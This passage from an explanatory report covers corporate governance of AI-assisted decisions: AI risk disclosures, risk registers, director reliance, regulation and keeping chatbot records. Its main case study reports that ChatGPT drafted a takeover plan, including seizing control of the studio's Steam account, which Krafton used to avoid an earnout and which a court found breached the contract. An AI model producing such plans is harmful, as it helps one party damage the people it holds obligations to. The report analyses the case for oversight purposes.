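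These filings mostly cover risks other than errors in AI output. In The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, reputational damage was the most common risk, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Forty-two companies cited risks from customer-facing AI, including wrong or inappropriate responses, and eighteen cited vendors as a way for attackers to get in. Only "a handful" of companies specifically addressed unreliable or erroneous AI content, according to The Pomerantz Monitor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Part of the reason may be that a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer becomes public quickly, whereas a wrong figure in a board paper may never come to light.

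Disclosure is also weak evidence of what a company does internally, because a company that checks every critical claim can file the same sentence about inaccurate AI output as one that checks none. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of these risk lists "inherently defensive". A company that leaves out a risk may be sued if it materialises, while adding a paragraph has almost no downside. A large part of the rise since 2023 could therefore be lawyers copying each other.

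Fewer companies describe what they do about the risk. In 2025, 24% of S&P 500 companies disclosed an AI policy or framework and 22% disclosed board oversight of AI, according to the advisory firm ISS-Corporate. Its parent company, ISS, reviewed a wider group of more than 3,000 US companies and found that only 245 disclosed any board oversight of AI, as summarised in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026).

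These low figures probably understate what companies do. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) cites a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, mostly at US public companies, in which 63% reported company-wide principles or a framework for AI. About half had a central AI committee, and 12% had no formal coordination. Companies can have a policy without publishing it, which would explain part of the gap between 24% and 63%. The respondents may also work at companies that take AI governance more seriously than most.

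The survey counts frameworks and committees, but a company can have both without recording any decision that depends on a model. Some regulators require registers for their own purposes, but these don't record board papers. Jones, commenting on the survey, found many companies "still working through who owns oversight" and how problems should reach senior managers, which suggests that the owner field would often be hard to fill in. The public evidence shows that most large companies acknowledge AI as a risk and that many have someone in charge of it, but not how many could produce an entry like the one for the freezer market.

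### When the register becomes paperwork

An experienced manager may object that the register will become routine paperwork. Staff will copy last quarter's entries, owners will write "review in progress", and the company will spend time describing unchecked claims instead of checking them. The objection is reasonable, because fifty entries at two hours each take 100 hours, enough to check about a dozen claims properly. A full register can also make a board feel safer than it is.

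The best reply is to give an entry consequences. In the freezer entry, the company may not sign until someone has looked at the maintenance records. If nobody does, the deal stops without anyone having to object. This matters because the entry's owner, the head of acquisitions, wants the purchase to go ahead and is unlikely to halt it herself. She could ask the finance director to lift the hold, but he would have to give a signed reason and would share the blame if the market turned out to be half the estimated size.

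Delaying a deal also costs money. Suppose a two-week delay gives a rival time to bid and costs the company €2 million on average. If a false figure would lead to a €60 million loss and a check has an 80% chance of exposing it, waiting is worth the cost only if the chance of error is above about 4%. At 3%, the finance director would be right to sign. This decision therefore depends on the estimated likelihood of error, unlike the decision to spend €5,000 on a check that delays nothing. Starting the check before the vote may avoid the delay, which is another reason to start early.

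If every entry can stop a decision, people will try to keep their decisions out of the register or define reopening events so narrowly that they never happen. Restricting the register to decisions above a set amount helps with the first problem, because staff have fewer entries to resent and auditors can check the list against the board's minutes. To avoid overly narrow reopening events, someone other than the owner should write them.

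A company can partly assess whether its register works by counting the decisions that an entry has stopped, reopened or changed. If it makes fifty decisions a year, each with an independent 2% chance of serious error, it has about a 5% chance of going three years without one. If the register has changed no decisions in that time, it has probably missed something or the company has overestimated its risk. But if one shared fault causes the errors and has an independent 2% chance of occurring each year, the chance of three years without an error is about 94%, and the company can learn very little from the count.

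A quicker test is to pick ten entries that should have been reopened, for example because a source was withdrawn or a price changed, and ask each owner what they did.

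## Legal duties, and records as evidence

If a decision leads to a lawsuit, the other side may be able to read the board paper, the register entry, the staff's messages and any saved chatbot conversations. A dispute between the South Korean video game company Krafton and the former owners of an American studio shows how a court can use such records. Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about US companies, decided the first phase of the case on 16 March 2026.

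### The Krafton earnout

In October 2021, Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the maker of the game Subnautica. It paid US$500 million upfront and promised an earnout, a later payment of up to US$250 million if the studio's revenue was high enough (Will, 2026, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*).

The contract left operational control with the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and with Ted Gill, who ran the business. They could decide when to launch a game, and kept this control as long as the studio employed any one of them. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, such as a felony, gross misconduct or an intentional act of dishonesty.

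The earnout formula explains why control over launches mattered. In millions of US dollars, Krafton owed

earnout = 3.12 × (R − 69.8), up to a maximum of 250

where R is the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline that the sellers could extend by six months. The payment reached its maximum at revenue of about US$150 million. Between those two levels, each extra dollar of revenue cost Krafton US$3.12, so Krafton stood to gain if sales came after the deadline. An expert witness, Ryan Bubb, testified that operational control was the sellers' main protection against such a delay.

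By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release Subnautica 2 in early access on 14 August, which means selling the game unfinished and improving it with players' feedback. Krafton's finance staff forecast an earnout of US$191.8 million in their base case and US$242.2 million in their best case. Krafton valued the studio itself at about US$93.5 million, less than half the base-case payment. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, thought he had overpaid and feared that people would see him as a "pushover".

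Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him twice. Around 1 June, she told him the game was not in such bad shape, which could make Krafton's position debatable in "potential litigation". On 2 June, she wrote that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed the executives for cause, and that it would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, lawyers at Mayer Brown, attribute this warning to Krafton's legal team in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, but the court's opinion names Park.

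Kim then turned to ChatGPT. He complained to Park that it "starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out", and she sent him the contract's clause on operational control. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earn-out or take over the studio.

He also asked what to do if the negotiations failed. ChatGPT produced a plan with these main steps:

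- Tell fans, before the studio did, that Krafton's priority was quality.
- Lock down the rights to publish on Steam, the online store where the studio sold most of its computer games, and access to the game's code.
- Prepare material for a legal defence and consult outside advisers.
- Offer key staff incentives to stay, and line up replacements for those who left.
- Combine legal and financial pressure with offers of support.

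Will found that Krafton followed most of this plan over the next month. On 12 June, it posted a message on the studio's websites falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the game's development. It also took control of the Steam account, so the studio could not release the game. When talks over the earnout stalled, Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, wrote to Kim that "it might actually be easier to just do a takeover". On 1 July, Krafton dismissed all three executives. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

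### What the court decided

Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued on 10 July 2025. During the case, Krafton stopped citing the early release as its reason for the dismissals and argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three executives had downloaded confidential data.

Krafton's own records undermined the claim of secrecy. Notes from a February 2024 meeting showed that Park knew Cleveland would not work directly on Subnautica 2. Gill had entered the founders' pay cuts, from nearly US$400,000 to US$100,000 a year, in a personnel system that Krafton could read. Cleveland was spending only about four hours a week on the studio's business, mainly on a possible film, but he had told Krafton about his film work.

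McGuire and Cleveland downloaded about 172,000 files between them, and Gill exported his email, documents and messages. Will called this wrong, but she accepted that the three feared Krafton would lock them out and wanted to protect the studio's work. They had kept the data confidential and returned it. She held that an "intentional act of dishonesty" required an aim to deceive, and that Krafton had not proved one.

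She also applied a rule known as "mend the hold", which limits a party's ability to change its reasons once a lawsuit has begun. Krafton knew about the founders' reduced roles before it dismissed them but did not mention those roles in the dismissal letters, so it could not use them as a reason later. Krafton could rely on facts it discovered afterwards, such as the downloads, only if it proved that they amounted to cause and that it would have dismissed the three on those facts alone. The rule concerns contract disputes, but it gives any company a reason to record its actual grounds when it makes a decision.

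Will reinstated Gill as the studio's chief executive, with control over the launch and access to Steam. She didn't reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore the control the contract promised. She extended the earnout deadline to 15 September 2026 to make up for the 258 days of Gill's absence, and the sellers could still extend it by six months. She left money damages to a second phase.

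Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its options, according to PlayGround.ru's *Krafton не согласна с решением суда по поводу уволенных сотрудников Subnautica 2*. Within days the two sides were arguing again, this time over a message in which the manager Krafton had put in charge of the studio told staff that the game was ready for release in May. The executives' lawyers complained that only Gill could now make that decision. Krafton replied that the message was merely meant to celebrate a conclusion it had reached before the ruling, according to VGC's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO says publisher Krafton ‘self-servingly’ chose its release*.

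The second phase never produced a ruling, because Krafton announced on 1 July 2026 that the parties had settled and withdrawn all their lawsuits (The Korea Times, *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses*, 2026). Krafton did not disclose the terms (문, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*, 2026). *Krafton agrees to pay bonuses to Subnautica 2 devs* (PCGamesN, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that every employee of the studio will receive a bonus and that Gill is leaving by mutual agreement. The payment at stake was probably substantial, since the game had sold more than four million copies since May, and Krafton had forecast a large earnout based on sales of about 1.67 million by the end of 2025.

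### How far the chatbot was to blame

The Krafton case is a poor example of single-model dependency. Park and ChatGPT gave Kim broadly the same answer on the most important question, whether Krafton could escape the earnout, and he set both answers aside. A second chatbot would have added little, because Park, who knew the deal, had already warned him and sent him the relevant clause.

Whether a company can cancel a payment depends on the contract, and ChatGPT's plan did not answer that question. A request for a strategy if talks fail can produce a list of tactics without settling whether the contract allows them, and a reader who sees only the list may assume that somebody has checked. At Krafton, checking the plan against the contract would have taken minutes, because locking the studio out of Steam took away its control over launches.

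A reviewer can guard against this by asking to see the earlier questions as well as the final answer. If a manager asks whether a step is lawful, receives a discouraging reply and then asks how to carry it out, the decision paper should include the first reply. People can shop for advice among human lawyers too, but a chatbot makes it quicker and cheaper, and colleagues may never find out about the replies the manager ignored.

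The opinion doesn't set out what Krafton's lawyers advised about the takeover, though Kim had involved the legal department by the end of May. It is therefore unclear how much ChatGPT's plan influenced the company. Krafton might have taken the same steps without it, since a parent company that wants to stop a release could easily think of blocking the sales account.

Will used the exchanges mainly as evidence of motive. Together with Kim's messages to Park and Yoon, they supported her conclusion that Krafton wanted to avoid the payment and then looked for a reason to dismiss the executives. She did not rule on whether a chief executive may rely on a chatbot. Dhanawade and colleagues also read the opinion as setting no new legal standard for AI use.

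### When directors may rely on advice

Directors cannot check everything themselves, so the law lets them rely on other people within limits. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers advice from any other person if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

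If the freezer company were a Delaware corporation, this rule would probably protect most of its directors. They relied on a paper that employees had prepared, and nothing in it showed that the €1.8 billion market size came from a chatbot. The finance director would be in a weaker position if she had used a competitor's accounts to estimate the market at €900 million and kept quiet, because a director who has good reason to doubt a report can't rely on it in good faith.

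Companies have reason to label AI-written claims, even though the rule may seem to discourage it because a label such as "chatbot answer, not checked" gives a director a reason to ask questions that a bare number doesn't. Directors who arrange not to be told would have trouble claiming good faith. The company also bears the loss on a bad acquisition whether or not its directors are personally liable, so it benefits from the label even when they don't.

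In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's best-known case on the subject, the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company at US$55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They had no valuation study and relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk was not a report they could rely on, partly because Van Gorkom was poorly informed about the deal. Directors who approve a €140 million purchase after a short presentation of a chatbot's market estimate could face a similar argument, though the freezer company's board also had audited accounts and a valuation.

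A director who consults a chatbot herself has less protection. Section 141(e) refers to advice from a "person", and a chatbot is not legally a person. Her lawyer could argue that the company behind the chatbot was the adviser, but that company never studied the freezer market or agreed to advise on it. Even if a court accepted the argument, she would need reason to believe the chatbot was competent on the subject, such as a measured record of accuracy.

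It is better to have a qualified employee or outside expert check the AI's answer and report on it. The director can then rely on that person's work, provided they actually checked the answer.

Good-faith reliance protects directors from personal liability to the company and its shareholders, but it is no defence for a company that breaks a contract. Will noted that a company can breach a contract without intending to, so Krafton could have lost even if Kim had sincerely believed that ChatGPT's plan was lawful. Delaware's rule also would not have governed Kim's duties as a director, because Krafton is a South Korean company.

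Shareholders can also sue over the board's general supervision of AI. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warns in *Managing AI Risk* (2026) that directors of companies with AI-related losses may face *Caremark* suits, named after a 1996 Delaware case. Shareholders rarely win these suits, because they must show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up oversight or knowingly ignored the warnings it produced. One wrong estimate of market size would almost never be enough. A board that received quarterly lists of unchecked critical claims and never responded would be harder to defend, particularly if the claims concerned safety or legal compliance.

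### What regulated firms must do

Most rules for regulated firms apply to AI systems, suppliers or statistical models. Their detailed requirements usually don't cover a manager who asks a chatbot one question for one decision, even at a bank. The clearest example is the American guidance on model risk, whose 2026 version excludes generative AI.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for uses it classes as high-risk, though these duties do not apply yet. These uses include recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A company that uses such a system will have to assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

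Estimating the size of a freezer market isn't on the list, so the high-risk duties wouldn't cover the acquisition. They could apply if the same company used its chatbot to rank job applicants. Boards should therefore classify each use of a chatbot separately. Cleary Gottlieb mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover when discussing high-risk uses, but under the Act, that maximum applies only to prohibited practices. The limit for breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%.

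Two other regimes deal mainly with supplier dependency. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Australia's prudential standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires banks, insurers and pension funds to manage operational risk, keep critical operations running through disruption, and maintain a register of their material service providers.

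A European bank would normally list a chatbot subscription in its register of technology contracts. An Australian bank would list the vendor if it relied on the vendor for a critical operation or if the vendor exposed it to material operational risk. Neither entry would show that a manager had used the chatbot to value a company.

| Rules | What they mainly cover | Do they require a check on one chatbot answer in a board paper? |
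|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models (2026) | Statistical and similar models | No, it excludes generative AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses such as recruitment and personal credit | Not for an ordinary acquisition |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Technology risk and suppliers | No, but the vendor's contract belongs in the register |
| Australia's CPS 230 | Operational risk and important suppliers | Not specifically |

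A firm that falls outside these rules is still responsible for what it does with an AI's answer. Cleary Gottlieb advises that businesses remain accountable for the output of AI tools they buy from others. Its main example is the US Federal Trade Commission's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which allegedly failed to test, monitor and oversee an outside supplier's AI system. That system affected the public, whereas regulators have less reason to look at an internal market estimate. But if the firm repeats the estimate to investors, ordinary securities law applies to the statement, and having relied on a chatbot is a weak excuse.

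### Why a lawyer's involvement matters

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. These can include saved prompts and answers. Many European courts order much less disclosure, but a European company can still face an American case if it buys a US business, as the South Korean company Krafton did.

The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The law firm Sidley Austin says in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that Kim's exchanges were not privileged because he did not obtain the advice through a lawyer. This reading is sensible, but Will did not rule on the point in the opinion. Dhanawade and colleagues write more cautiously that communications with AI platforms "may not be privileged" and describe this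 area of law as developing rapidly.

Executives may misjudge whether their chatbot conversations can be used as evidence, because asking a chatbot a question can feel like a private consultation. Kim asked about a contract, a dispute and a legal defence, which people normally take to a lawyer. If he had asked Krafton's lawyers the same questions in confidence, the company would have had a much stronger claim to keep those exchanges out of court.

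A company could ask its lawyers to put questions to the chatbot, and legal privilege might then protect research into what a contract permits. Privilege is unlikely to protect a question about the European freezer market, which is a business matter even if a lawyer types it. Copying a lawyer into the email that contains the answer doesn't change that. Privilege also covers communications rather than the facts in them, so the other side could still ask a witness where the €1.8 billion came from.

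Privilege also makes a record less useful as proof of care. A company that wants to show a court how carefully its lawyers checked a claim will generally have to waive privilege, and the waiver can extend to related documents. A company that expects to rely on its records in its defence should therefore create most of them as ordinary business records and assume that an opponent will read them.

### Keeping prompts and deleting them

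The same record can help or harm a company depending on what the company does next. Park's message of 2 June showed that Krafton knew the risk and went ahead. If Kim had followed her advice and a shareholder had later complained about the cost of the earnout, the message would have been good evidence that he had considered the alternatives.

A risk register raises the same problem. Before the freezer purchase, the entry for the market size notes that nobody has looked at maintenance records. If the company then looks at them, the entry and the result together show a careful process. If it signs without looking, the entry shows that the company knew about the gap, and an opposing lawyer could use this against it.

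Keeping no records doesn't reduce the loss from a false market size, and it leaves the company to defend itself with the memories of people who may have left. A missing record can also look bad when the company's own policy requires one. For managers who think it safer to write nothing down, a more useful response is to keep entries factual, leave out jokes and speculation about blame, and end each entry with what the company did. If the company chose to accept the risk, the entry should give the reason.

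Deleting a damaging exchange is usually worse than keeping it. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the earnout. The court still learned of ChatGPT's answer, because he had already described it in a message to Park. He had also shared the later plan with Yoon, and that copy became an exhibit.

The court lost the context of the conversation. Kim wrote to Park that ChatGPT "now" starts to answer that cancelling is difficult, which may mean that earlier replies were more encouraging. Nobody outside the conversation can tell, and the wording may partly reflect translation. The full exchange might have shown what Kim asked and which clauses he supplied, and it might even have helped him.

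US courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, for example by allowing the inference that the evidence was unfavourable. Park had mentioned possible litigation around 1 June, but the opinion does not include the date when Kim deleted the chats. Will noted the deletion but did not penalise it in this phase. Dhanawade and colleagues thought the deletion might matter in the second phase, but the settlement ended that phase.

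In their advice on retention, lawyers focus first on what an opponent could find in a large archive, while audit guides focus on whether enough has been kept. Dhanawade and colleagues recommend treating AI exchanges like other unprivileged communications, with an appropriate retention policy, and warn that deletion may make matters worse. Sidley gives no retention period and stresses that prompts may become evidence. COSO and IBM Promontory want companies to keep enough of the prompts and outputs to reconstruct what happened.

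These aims conflict less than they seem to, because few exchanges support an important decision. If a company's staff generate 10,000 log entries a day and the company deletes them after 90 days, it will hold at most 900,000 entries at a time, compared with 3.65 million if it kept them for a year. But it would also delete the 3 March exchange about the freezer market on 1 June, a month before it was due to sign the purchase.

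The company can avoid this by saving the AI exchange alongside the decision paper as soon as somebody marks the claim as critical. Nine saved exchanges would cover all the AI-written critical claims in the acquisition, including two from the consultant. The company should keep them as long as it keeps the board paper, but it can delete routine questions about spelling or travel on its normal schedule.

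The saved copy should include the whole conversation, not just the answer the analyst used. If she asked four times and received €0.9 billion, €1.1 billion, €1.2 billion and €1.8 billion, a record of the last answer alone would mislead the board and a court. The company should keep the evidence from any independent check in the same file, because a prompt shows where a claim came from but not whether it is correct.

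Once the company expects a dispute, it must suspend routine deletion of anything relevant. Lawyers call this a legal hold. The hold must cover chatbot accounts as well as email, including private accounts that staff used for work. The company might not control those private accounts or even know about them, so the hold notice should tell employees to preserve their own chatbot conversations and report which tools they used. Whoever sends the notice should also confirm that the chatbot's settings do not automatically erase old conversations.
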